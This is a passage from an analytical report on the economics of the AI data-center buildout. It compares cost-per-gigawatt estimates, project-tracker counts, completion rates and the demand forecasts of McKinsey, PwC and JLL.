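The three campuses together cost $61 billion for about 4.2 GW, or $14.5 billion per gigawatt. That is about 12 percent more than Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power, and roughly 45 percent more than Epoch AI's figure on the same basis. Developers' totals may include interest and fees that construction costs leave out. Even so, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power looks about right, and possibly low.

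Van Nieuwerburgh's allowance of $2 billion per gigawatt for power is harder to check. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for a proposed campus of up to 6 GW in Arizona. If SpaceX builds all 6 GW, that is $0.6 billion per gigawatt, less than a third of his allowance. But grid upgrades are only part of the cost of supplying a site with power, and this one may need gas turbines until its grid connection is ready.

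None of these projects can be used to check the $28 billion figure for machines, which are the largest part of every cost estimate and the part with the least public evidence. Carpinelli and colleagues note that even statistical agencies might have trouble measuring the price of AI servers because GPU costs have risen so quickly.

### What moves the price

**Racks.** Published prices for Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks range from $3 million, in the table by Carpinelli and colleagues, to about $5 million, in Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*. The venture-capital firm uses $5.68 million to calculate the cost of owning a rack. Rack prices affect the cost of a gigawatt more than any other single item. With about 1,170 racks on a 200 MW campus, each extra $1 million per rack adds $5.9 billion per gigawatt.

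Carpinelli and colleagues describe the few companies that design and make the chips as oligopolies with high profit margins. Prices could therefore fall without any improvement in technology if buyers found good alternatives to Nvidia. Google and Amazon already use chips of their own design, yet nearly all these cost estimates assume Nvidia racks. A memory shortage, by contrast, raises the price of a rack, because memory is an expensive component built into the accelerator package.

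Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time, and it uses the same price regardless of when a site opens. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that the cost of a whole campus rises by 4 percent a year. Groww's construction figures, $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 and $11.3 million in 2026, imply growth of 6.6 percent a year. If building and power costs keep rising at that rate from 2025 while machine costs stay flat, a gigawatt would cost about $48 billion in 2032, an average rise of 2.4 percent a year. Under Van Nieuwerburgh's assumption, it would cost $54 billion.

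**Buildings.** Denser racks are one reason construction costs have risen. Turner & Townsend adds 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling, and denser racks are also harder to power. In Groww's example, a future one-megawatt rack using today's 54-volt equipment would need around 18,500 amps and up to 200 kg of copper-based hardware, so designers will have to change how they deliver power inside the building.

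Judging by the Michigan and Hyperion campuses, some sites already appear to cost around $15 million per megawatt, including their power supply. If building costs rose from $10 million per megawatt to between $15 million and $20 million, each gigawatt would cost $5 billion to $10 billion more.

Standard designs could offset some of this. Chip vendors now publish reference designs for the racks, power equipment and cooling together, and suppliers build matching modules in factories and test them before delivery. Analysys Mason's *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (2026) describes how specialist AI cloud companies use these modules, along with sites that already have a grid connection, such as former cryptocurrency mines. Halving the cost of the facility would save $5.5 billion per gigawatt, but the whole campus would be only 13 percent cheaper because the machines would still cost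 the same.

**Labor.** ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that construction in China costs $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt, just over half of Van Nieuwerburgh's US figure, and attributes the lower cost to cheaper labor and faster building. Labor has less effect on the full price of an AI campus. It makes up about 9 percent of McKinsey's world total, so if the US share is similar, a 20 percent rise in wages would add about $0.7 billion per gigawatt.

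**Tariffs.** Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips, and much of the server assembly is done in Mexico and Asia. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that imports of computers and parts equal more than half of US investment in information-processing equipment. A 10 percent tariff on all IT equipment would add at most $2.8 billion per gigawatt. The increase would be smaller if some of the equipment is American-made or exempt, or if suppliers absorb some of the tariff.

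**On-site generation.** Van Nieuwerburgh, Epoch AI, and Carpinelli and colleagues all assume that the campus buys its electricity, so their estimates exclude the cost of a power plant. A plant would add roughly $2 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt at the cost McKinsey assumes for new generation.

Owners have a strong reason to pay that cost if the grid connection is late. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage, a gigawatt of IT load uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. The annual capital charge on its $26 billion of machines and networks is about $6.2 billion, so a company whose equipment sits idle for a year loses about twice the cost of the power plant. As more developers face long waits for a grid connection, more are likely to build their own power supply, and cost estimates that assume grid power will be too low for those sites.

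### The effect on a 100 GW total

A difference of $10 billion per gigawatt changes the cost of 100 GW by $1 trillion. Goldman Sachs lists the cost and complexity of data centers among the assumptions that could materially change its total. The table starts from Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, or $4.1 trillion for 100 GW, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Per GW | On 100 GW |
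|---|---|---|
| Racks cost $5 million instead of $4 million | +$5.9 billion | +$590 billion |
| Racks cost $3 million | −$5.9 billion | −$590 billion |
| Facility costs $15 million per MW instead of $11 million | +$4 billion | +$400 billion |
| Facility costs $20 million per MW | +$9 billion | +$900 billion |
| Facility costs half as much | −$5.5 billion | −$550 billion |
| Owners build their own power plants | +$2.2–3.2 billion | +$220–320 billion |
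| 10 percent tariff on all IT equipment | +$2.8 billion | +$280 billion |
| Wages rise by 20 percent | +$0.7 billion | +$70 billion |
| PUE is 1.3 instead of 1.2 | −$2.2 billion | −$220 billion |

Several of these changes could happen together. With $5 million racks, a facility at $15 million per megawatt and on-site power plants, a gigawatt costs about $54 billion, within the range Nvidia gave. With $3 million racks and a facility at half the price, it costs about $30 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure. The same 100 GW could therefore cost from $3 trillion to $5.4 trillion. The increases are more likely to happen together than separately, because a rush to build raises the prices of chips, electrical equipment and skilled labor at the same time.

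A higher price per gigawatt does not always raise total spending. Multiplying capacity by price assumes that companies will build the same number of gigawatts at any price. If they instead have a fixed $4.1 trillion to spend, a rise from $41 billion to $51 billion per gigawatt cuts the capacity they can afford from 100 GW to about 80 GW.

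## How much planned capacity gets built

Developers announce far more capacity than they finish, and the cost per gigawatt applies only to what they finish. The United States has no official register of data centers, so forecasters depend on private trackers, which compile lists from permits, utility filings, company statements and satellite images. On every list that covers all announced projects, planned capacity far exceeds operating capacity, but the trackers' totals differ by a factor of two or more.

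### What the trackers show

The broadest figure for US operating capacity is 451 Research's estimate of 62.2 GW in March 2026, according to S&P Global. *Data centers in the United States* (2026), a list from the market-intelligence firm Cleanview, concentrates on AI and hyperscale sites. One version of Cleanview's page from June 2026 listed 751 operating sites with 31.3 GW, and another from the same month listed 688 with 24.4 GW. Both listed a little over 330 GW of planned capacity.

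The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie tracks the pipeline of data centers that are announced, planned or under construction but not yet operating. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026) reports that the firm's US pipeline grew from 93 GW at the end of 2024 to 241 GW at the end of 2025. Connelly (2026), in *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*, gives 331 GW after the first quarter of 2026. Wood Mackenzie counted only 36 GW of additions in that quarter, so more than 50 GW of the 90 GW increase must come from revisions, projects it had previously missed or a wider definition of the pipeline.

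Developers are actively working on 43 percent of the 331 GW, or about 142 GW. Just over half of the projects are past the permitting stage, but they account for only 32 percent of the capacity, about 106 GW, because the largest projects tend to be the least advanced.

Three other lists cover different sets of data centers. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) counts projects for the land-data company LandGate. Sightline Climate, a data firm, tracks sites larger than 50 MW that developers have announced worldwide since 2024. *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (FXStreet, 2026) gives Sightline's later totals. Epoch AI covers only data centers with specialized AI hardware.

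| Tracker | Date | Operating | Not yet operating | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | March 2026 | 62.2 GW | Not given | All US data centers |
| Connelly | After Q1 2026 | Not given | 331 GW | Disclosed US projects |
| Cleanview | June 2026 | 24.4–31.3 GW | 332–333 GW | US sites, mainly large ones |
| FXStreet | Sept 2026 | 12.3 GW | 20.6 GW under construction, about 115 GW announced | Sites over 50 MW announced since 2024, worldwide |
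| Hispa | Nov 2026 | About 3,500 projects | 3,045 projects | US projects |
| Cleanview | Dec 2026 | 1,571 buildings | 604 under construction, 3,064 planned | Individual US buildings |
| Epoch AI | Late 2026 | 20.4 GW | Not given | 99 AI sites, mostly US |

### Why the lists disagree

A "data center" can be a campus, a building or a few rooms. Cleanview counts buildings, while some directories count each company's rooms in a shared building separately, so a change of unit can look like a construction boom. Construction Dive (2026) found that the number of operating projects on Cleanview's list rose by 124 percent between March 16 and August 24, 2026. Developers cannot have more than doubled the country's data centers in five months, so Cleanview must have widened its coverage, changed its unit or done both.

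Trackers also differ in how they separate AI from other computing. Cleanview doesn't label sites as AI because most new campuses can serve both AI and ordinary cloud customers. Trackers define "planned" differently too. Pew Research Center, which uses a directory called Data Center Map, puts land-banked sites in the same category as buildings already under construction.

For cost estimates, how phases are counted matters more. Cleanview lists Hyperion at 6.5 GW, its size at full build-out, while the announced price in Van Nieuwerburgh's paper is for about 2 GW. In San Marcos, Texas, the developer Cloudburst plans a 1.2 GW campus and meant to open the first 50 MW in 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found public estimates that assumed the whole 1.2 GW would open that year. Such estimates overstate the site's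 2026 capacity by a factor of 24, and the other 1.15 GW later gets reported as delayed, although the developer never promised it for 2026.

The capacity of even large operating sites is hard to measure. For SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, Cleanview lists 1,836 MW of power capacity and Epoch AI lists 1,246 MW of IT load. Cooling and other overhead would have to use about a third of the site's power to explain the whole difference. For Amazon's New Carlisle campus, Cleanview lists 1,032 MW of power capacity and Epoch AI lists 1,037 MW of IT load. These two figures can't both be right for the same date, because the computers can't use more power than the site draws.

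Counts of capacity under construction differ just as widely. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports over 23 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, while MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) reports more than 47 GW about two months later. At a PUE of 1.3, Arnold's figure is equivalent to about 30 GW of facility power. The remaining gap of 17 GW is too large to come from two months of new starts, so the two counts probably define construction differently or cover different sites.

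### Counting only AI sites

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives a much lower figure for AI-oriented capacity in the United States. It counts 9.2 GW in 2024 and projects 35.3 GW in 2030 from plans that companies have disclosed. Xie and colleagues worked site by site because they wanted to estimate greenhouse-gas emissions, which depend on where each site gets its electricity.

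One study began with an inventory of 9,946 data centers of every kind around the world, drawn from about 15,000 web pages from operators, governments, utilities and others. Operators rarely disclose which data centers are for AI, so the study examined evidence on 451 candidates, of which 181 met its standard for documented AI use.

The researchers trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, a machine-learning model that combines many simple splits of the data, to find sites that resemble those 181. Its inputs are power capacity, rack density, cooling design, use of liquid cooling, PUE and size. The researchers did not label the remaining sites as non-AI, because a lack of public evidence may only mean that the operator has not disclosed AI use.

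They condensed the results into threshold rules and tested them on companies not used to train the model. If 15 percent of the sites a rule picks out have documented AI use, compared with 5 percent of all sites in the test group, the rule scores 3 (15 divided by 5). A score above 1 means the rule finds known AI sites more often than picking at random would.

Xie and colleagues give confirmed AI sites full weight. For a borderline site, they add random noise to the classification 5,000 times and use the share of runs that place the site in the AI group as its weight. A 500 MW site placed in that group in 3,000 runs would have a weight of 0.6 and count as 300 MW. They caution that the weight is neither a calibrated probability that a site is for AI nor the share of its electricity that AI uses. They also multiply each project's capacity by a realization factor that depends on its stage of development.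 If that factor were one-half, the same site would count as 150 MW.

Texas has 12.1 GW of the 2030 total, up from 1.9 GW in 2024, followed by Louisiana with 3.8 GW, Pennsylvania with 3.6 GW and Virginia with 3.0 GW. Four campuses account for 10.1 GW, or 29 percent of the US figure: Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas, Hyperion, Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania (which has no disclosed operator) and Stargate Abilene. Losing one or two of them would noticeably lower the national total.

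The 35.3 GW is far below Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW, partly because it covers a shorter period. His figure is the capacity that opens from 2025 through 2032, while the 35.3 GW is all the capacity running in 2030. Subtracting the 9.2 GW that already existed in 2024 leaves 26 GW of additions to compare with his total. On the level and rising schedules used earlier for that total, between 107 GW and 137 GW would open by the end of 2030, so the shorter period explains 46 to 76 GW of the gap.

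Much of the rest of the gap comes from counting only AI sites, which make up 29 percent of the world capacity that Xie and colleagues observe for 2030. If the same share applied to Van Nieuwerburgh's additions, they would shrink to between 31 GW and 40 GW. AI sites probably make up a larger share of American capacity, since Xie and colleagues project that the United States has 73 percent of the world's AI-oriented capacity. In that case, their discounts for uncertain sites and their need for public documents would explain more of the gap.

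35.3 GW looks low as a forecast. The sites that Epoch AI tracks already have 20.4 GW of facility power, most of it probably in the United States. The country would reach 35.3 GW at the end of 2030 by adding only about 4 GW of AI capacity a year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that large sites added nearly 6 GW worldwide in 2025. The study is more useful as a low count, because it includes only what companies have documented and marks down the doubtful cases. At $41 billion per gigawatt, its 26 GW of additions would cost about $1.1 trillion.

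### One campus, several grid requests

Totals based on requests for grid connections are much higher than totals based on lists of sites, because a developer who wants one campus often applies to several utilities and builds wherever power is available first. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) explains that companies also reserve power for tentative projects because a place in the queue costs little. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, calls the extra sites phantom projects, according to the American Public Power Association.

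Texas has the most extreme queue. By April 2026 its main grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 410 GW, over 87 percent of it for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis judge 311 GW of the data-center requests to be phantom demand, which leaves roughly 46 GW for data centers.

Fees and deposits are a better test of how serious applicants are. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that Ohio Power's queue fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW when it introduced a tariff that required large customers to commit money. Texas now asks applicants to document that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative filings there have slowed.

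Signed agreements are stronger evidence that capacity will be built. Connelly counts 195 GW with signed construction or supply agreements at the top US utilities, and another 107 GW in advanced discussions. The total of 302 GW nearly matches the 303 GW labeled "high confidence" in Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026), so about a third of the capacity with that label seems to have no signed agreement yet.

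Duplicates also distort completion rates. A completion rate is the share of pipeline capacity in operation by a given date. If a company asks three utilities for 500 MW each and builds one 500 MW campus, the completion rate is 33 percent, although the company built everything it wanted. A forecaster who removes the two duplicates and then applies the 33 percent rate to the remaining 500 MW discounts for the duplicates twice and forecasts 167 MW instead of 500 MW.

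People sometimes estimate how much planned data-center capacity will be built from the completion rate for power plants, which wait in a similar queue for grid connection. Of the capacity that power developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by FXStreet. Power producers have different costs, revenues and reasons for quitting than data-center developers, so the 13 percent is more a warning that many projects drop out of queues that are cheap to enter than a forecast for data centers.

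### How many projects slip

Sightline has the clearest record for a full year. Of 110 projects due to open in 2025, developers delayed 26 percent and quietly changed the target dates of another 10 percent, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). About 64 percent kept to their schedules.

Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity planned worldwide for 2026 would not be finished by the end of that year. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and 11 GW showed no progress beyond an announcement. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. The claim that half of American data centers were late or cancelled came from this prediction.

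Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dispute it. They say satellite images show that the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Their forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent in six months, and their forecast for leased sites changed by less than 5 percent. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has an interest in the argument. But its main point is sound. A site announced in 2025 with no permits, customer or equipment was never likely to open in 2026, so a missed date is better evidence that the announcement was unrealistic than that construction is slow.

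Delays affect serious projects. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, found that about 40 percent of large US sites due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies deny this. SynMax also reports that the median site came online five months sooner in 2025. These findings can both be true if developers are building faster than before but still missing their announced dates.

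The next year looks similar. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), citing Sightline's figures, reports that only about 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction by early 2026. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *America's Data-Center Build-Out*, JPMorgan found that more than 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 had not started and another 7 percent was officially late.

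Some low percentages include projects that have not had time to finish, so they are not completion rates. FXStreet stresses that only 8 percent of the capacity announced since the start of 2024 is running, but a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so most of those projects could not have finished yet. Ansar and colleagues put North American delivery in 2024 at 58 percent of expectations by dividing 1,749 MW of new supply by more than 3,000 MW of construction activity. If sites take 18 to 24 months to build, that figure would be below 100 percent even if every site were on time.

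Outright cancellations are harder to count because developers seldom announce them. Sergent (2026), in *Mapped*, found that of more than 3,000 projects on a Cleanview list, 45 (about 1.5 percent) had been cancelled and about 450 had no completion date. The 1.5 percent is far below the historical abandonment rate of about a third, partly because most of the projects are new and abandoned ones stay on the list.

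Downsizing is even harder to see than cancellation. A company that announces 2 GW and builds 300 MW can list the other 1.7 GW on its website for years without cancelling it. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Reality bytes*, only the initial phases of some of the largest planned campuses, in Wyoming and New Mexico, are under development.

### Power, equipment, chips and neighbors

Electricity is the most common reason for a long delay. Ansar and colleagues report that a developer can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, but that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia can last seven years. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

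Many developers now plan to generate their own power. Thomas identified 59 such data centers with about 90 GW of announced capacity, more than a quarter of all planned US capacity. These developers first need turbines or engines, but Global Energy Monitor (2026) found that more than half of the gas projects tied to data centers have no named manufacturer, and nearly a quarter have no start year.

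Transformers are also scarce. FXStreet, citing Wood Mackenzie, reports average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid. Other electrical gear often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more. Brennan Church, an engineering director at the developer Hut 8, told Construction Dive that a crew can finish a building's shell, but "if the gear isn't onsite, you're not energizing." There is also a shortage of electricians and other skilled tradespeople, and training more takes years.

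Chips cause fewer delays in these accounts, though they can force late changes to a building. Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, fell behind partly because of redesign problems with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Permits, weather and construction trouble added to the delay.

McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that local opposition ended 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans stopped four and developers withdrew five. The 16 projects represented $64 billion of planned investment. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that is about 1.6 GW, or 4 to 5 GW if the announced prices covered only buildings and power supply. Wood Mackenzie added 36 GW to its pipeline in one quarter of 2026, so cancellations on this scale barely reduce the national total.

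Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in New Mexico, shows how the obstacles combine. The developers planned to run it on two gas plants and applied for separate permits, each with emissions just under the limit for a major polluter. State officials found that both could exceed that limit. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

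The campus was publicly scheduled to be operating in late 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reports that Oracle is keeping its schedule, though it warned its partners in September that power might be late. Cleanview lists the site, which would have 2.45 GW at full build-out, as under construction. This fits its definition because work has started there.

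A lack of money can also keep planned capacity from being built. The largest campus on Cleanview's construction list is Nscale's 6.6 GW site in West Virginia. 정 reports that Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with Nscale if Nscale fails to raise the construction money or misses its deadline.

### Late, moved and cancelled

A delay lowers a cost estimate only if it pushes spending past the estimate's end date. Cancellation removes all the spending except what the developer has already paid.

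A cancelled project lowers total investment only if nobody builds that capacity elsewhere before the estimate's end date. Hyperscalers hold land in many places, and when one county turns them down, they often file again in another. Transformer makers have order books three to four years long and can pass a cancelled order to the next buyer.

The table applies a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt to 200 GW of planned capacity, for a total of $8.2 trillion if developers finish everything on time. It assumes that every unfinished site opens one year after the end date, and that by the end date its owner has paid two-thirds of the cost of buildings and power supply but nothing for machines.

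| Completion rate | Finished by the end date | Cost of finished sites | Spent by the end date on late sites | Spent after the end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 GW | $2.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| 60% | 120 GW | $4.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 90% | 180 GW | $7.4 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion |

Each percentage point of planned capacity that gets built costs $82 billion. With 30 percent completed by the end date, cumulative spending by then is $3.7 trillion if the other sites are late and about $2.5 trillion if developers cancel them before construction. The difference is larger after that date, because owners still have to spend $4.5 trillion on late sites but nothing on cancelled ones.

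A reasonable completion rate depends on which projects the list includes. A rate near 30 percent suits a list of every announcement, such as Wood Mackenzie's, where 32 percent of the capacity is past permitting. Van Nieuwerburgh's 35 percent is similar. A rate of about 60 percent is close to the historical record of Brandsaas and colleagues. A rate of 90 percent makes sense only for sites that already have land, power and permits, and have equipment on order.

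## Estimates from forecasts of computing demand

A project list shows what developers hope to build. Other forecasters start with the customers and estimate how much computing they will want. McKinsey's $6.7 trillion is the best-known result. The method has three steps:

1. Forecast how much computation people, companies and AI developers will use.
2. Convert that into gigawatts, using the amount of work a gigawatt of equipment can do and the share of the time it is busy.
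3. Subtract the capacity that already exists, multiply the rest by a cost per gigawatt, and add the cost of replacing old machines.

Small changes in the second step greatly affect the estimate. If demand for computation grows tenfold in five years while the work done per gigawatt triples, capacity has to grow by a factor of 3.3. If owners also keep their machines busy 50 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, capacity has to grow by a factor of only 2.7.

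The demand comes from training, which builds an AI model, and from inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. JLL thinks inference could overtake training in 2027, and McKinsey expects it to be larger by 2030. As inference's share grows, forecasts depend more on how millions of people use AI and less on the plans of a few AI developers.

Unlike a project list, a demand forecast has no phantom projects to remove, and it covers campuses for 2029 and 2030 that nobody has proposed yet. But customers can want more capacity than builders can deliver. McKinsey's *Data center demands*, a description of the chart behind its forecast, gives 13 GW of new AI capacity for 2025, more than twice the nearly 6 GW that Axios reported for large sites. Smaller sites and AI servers in older buildings may explain part of the gap.

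### McKinsey's three scenarios

McKinsey forecasts that global demand for AI data-center capacity will reach 156 GW by 2030, with 125 GW of that added from 2025 on. Annual additions rise from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030. The forecast draws on reports by Nvidia and the research firms Gartner and IDC, so it is not fully independent of estimates that start from chip sales.

McKinsey also published a high and a low scenario for AI. The table divides each total by the capacity added and splits the result using the breakdown that MUFG reprinted. The parts do not always add up because the published figures are rounded.

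| Scenario | AI capacity added | Total | Cost per GW added | IT equipment | Data-center infrastructure | Power generation and transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion | $23 billion | $13 billion | $3 billion |
| Baseline | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion | $26 billion | $13 billion | $2 billion |
| Constrained | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion | $33 billion | $13 billion | $3 billion |

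The cost per new gigawatt is highest in the low scenario, where companies build least, and the whole difference is in IT equipment. This is because McKinsey includes the cost of replacing accelerators every four years, in existing data centers as well as new ones. Accelerators installed by the end of 2026 need replacing by 2030 even if growth stalls, and in the low scenario that cost is spread over fewer new gigawatts.

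The three totals almost exactly equal $1.1 trillion plus $33 billion for each gigawatt added. The $1.1 trillion is about what the replacements should cost. The world had about 31 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2024, and in the baseline it adds roughly another 28 GW in 2025 and 2026. Between scenarios, spending on IT equipment rises by about $17 billion per extra gigawatt. At that price, replacing the IT equipment in those 59 GW once would cost about $1 trillion.

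$33 billion is a better guide than $42 billion to what McKinsey thinks a new gigawatt costs. About $3 billion of it pays for power plants and transmission. The other $30 billion is at the bottom of the $30 billion to $41 billion range for a US campus with 2025 equipment. McKinsey's baseline average of $42 billion is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion only by coincidence, because McKinsey includes replacements and power plants, which he leaves out, but allows much less for IT equipment. At his $28 billion per gigawatt for IT equipment, McKinsey's baseline would be about $2 trillion higher.

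The $1.5 trillion for traditional computing is even less useful as a price for new capacity. McKinsey expects this capacity to grow by only about 26 GW between 2025 and 2030, yet it allots $1.1 trillion to hardware. That is $42 billion per added gigawatt, even though these servers cost less per watt than AI servers. Most of the money probably pays for new servers in existing data centers.

### The American share

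McKinsey's *The data center balance*, an August 2025 guide for state governments, puts the US share at more than 40 percent, or at least $2.7 trillion, for data centers of all kinds. If the same share applies to AI data centers, the US total for AI is about $2.1 trillion, ranging from $1.5 trillion to $3.2 trillion across the three scenarios.

Two of McKinsey's other figures support the 40 percent. *Colocation data centers* (2026) puts installed capacity in 2025 at 36 GW in the United States and 83 GW worldwide, which gives the United States 43 percent. *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* forecasts that US capacity will grow from about 30 GW in 2025 to 90 GW or more in 2030. An increase of 60 GW would be about 43 percent of the growth McKinsey expects worldwide.

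The AI figure is less certain because AI data centers are more concentrated in the United States than data centers in general. The 73 percent US share that Xie and colleagues projected for 2030 may be too high, since their method is biased toward places where companies disclose their plans, but 40 percent looks like a minimum. If the share were 50 percent, US spending on AI data centers would be $2.6 trillion.

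Developers could supply 60 GW by finishing 18 percent of the 331 GW in Wood Mackenzie's US pipeline. Van Nieuwerburgh's total implies that roughly twice as much, between 107 GW and 137 GW, will open by the end of 2030. Most of the difference between McKinsey's and Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates for the same years therefore comes from how much they expect companies to build.

### Restated, not revised

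McKinsey made its forecast in April 2025 and has since repeated it without changing the main figures. The colocation article, which accompanies a June 2026 report, still forecasts that world demand will grow from about 82 GW in 2025 to about 220 GW in 2030, with AI demand growing from 44 GW to 155 GW. The article's only new dollar figure is McKinsey's estimate that global investment, excluding IT hardware, may exceed $1.7 trillion through 2030.

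Other forecasters have raised their numbers. Between November 2025 and June 2026, JPMorgan added $400 billion to its forecast of world spending on AI and data centers, which is now about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). The research firm Dell'Oro nearly doubled its January forecast in August and now expects worldwide data-center capex to pass $3 trillion a year by 2030, according to Lagonsin's *Dell'Oro lifts data centre capex forecast on AI demand* (2026).

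McKinsey's April 2025 estimate of $6.7 trillion over six years averages $1.1 trillion a year. If Dell'Oro's forecast for 2030 is right, spending in that year alone would equal almost half of McKinsey's total. McKinsey's estimate is best treated as what a careful forecaster expected at the time. In the same article, McKinsey described chief executives who hesitated to invest at the maximum level because they could not see future demand clearly. Van Nieuwerburgh now cites a projection that the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure will exceed $800 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 level.

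### PwC's forecast to 2050

The largest published total comes from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which in September 2026 forecast $31.6 trillion in data-center capital spending worldwide through 2050, including $15.1 trillion (48 percent) in the United States. The forecasts, which PwC commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics, cover 46 countries and territories.

Oxford Economics began with the long-run relationship between economic activity and the use of digital services. It assumed that each country's demand for web and data services follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, growing fast at first and slowing as the market fills up, and scaled the curve by the country's expected economic growth. From this it derived a world total in megawatts of IT load.

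It then divided the total among countries using a regression on 11 variables, including electricity prices, semiconductor trade and the presence of hyperscalers. For the years to 2030 it also used the pipeline of planned projects, so the near-term forecast shares some of the weaknesses of project lists. It converted megawatts to costs using construction costs from Turner & Townsend and its own research on equipment prices, assuming that equipment is replaced every four to six years.

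Annual spending worldwide rises from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050, all in 2025 dollars. If spending rises evenly from 2026 to 2030, it adds up to about $4.75 trillion over those five years, so about 85 percent of the $31.6 trillion total falls after 2030.

A US share of 48 percent of the $4.75 trillion is about $2.3 trillion for 2026–2030. This is an approximation and not PwC's own figure. The 48 percent is an average over the period to 2050, and the share in the next few years could differ. At 43 percent the US total would be $2.0 trillion, and at 55 percent $2.6 trillion. Inflation of 2.5 percent a year would raise the $2.3 trillion to about $2.5 trillion in nominal dollars.

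PwC's estimate leaves out 2025, which McKinsey's includes. Extending PwC's growth rate back a year adds about $0.35 trillion, for a total of roughly $2.6 trillion. McKinsey's different model gives nearly the same US figure to 2030, $2.7 trillion. This agreement is less reassuring because the yearly figures don't fit recent spending very well. PwC's $800 billion for the whole world in 2026 is no more than the projected capex of five American companies, although that capex also covers things other than data centers.

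PwC's forecast also rises much more slowly than other recent ones. Bank of America expects world spending to rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $2.93 trillion in 2030, according to ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026). If spending grows evenly between those years, the five-year total is about $10 trillion, twice PwC's. The consultancy Bain is closer to PwC, expecting annual AI infrastructure spending of up to $1.5 trillion by 2031, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026).

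In PwC's forecast, annual spending grows by about 8 percent a year to 2030 and then by about 2.5 percent a year, close to the usual growth rate of the world economy. Growth is this slow because the model ties demand to GDP and to curves that flatten over time, which would produce a similar path almost regardless of what AI turns out to do. The forecast may well be right for 2045, but it is a weak guide to spending in 2028.

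PwC's alternative scenarios range from about $22 trillion to $50 trillion by 2050. For the high scenario, Oxford Economics assumed that AI use everywhere grows as fast as it has in the United Arab Emirates, the current leader in adoption. PwC does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

In the scenario that matters most before 2030, the United States and China escalate their export controls on chips. World spending drops to about half the central figure by 2030 and recovers later. If it fell steadily to that level, the derived US total for 2026–2030 would be about $1.6 trillion instead of $2.3 trillion. The US total in this scenario would probably be somewhat higher than that, because PwC expects the Americas to lose proportionally less than any other major region.

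### JLL's two trillions

JLL's $3 trillion estimate covers about 100 GW of new capacity worldwide from 2026 to 2030, or $30 billion per gigawatt for buildings and IT equipment. This figure is low partly because JLL expects AI to make up only half of data-center workloads by 2030. JLL allows $1 trillion to $2 trillion for IT equipment, which is $10 million to $20 million per megawatt. Fitting out space for AI can cost $25 million per megawatt. Because the estimate covers only new capacity, it also appears to leave out replacement equipment for the roughly 100 GW that already exists.

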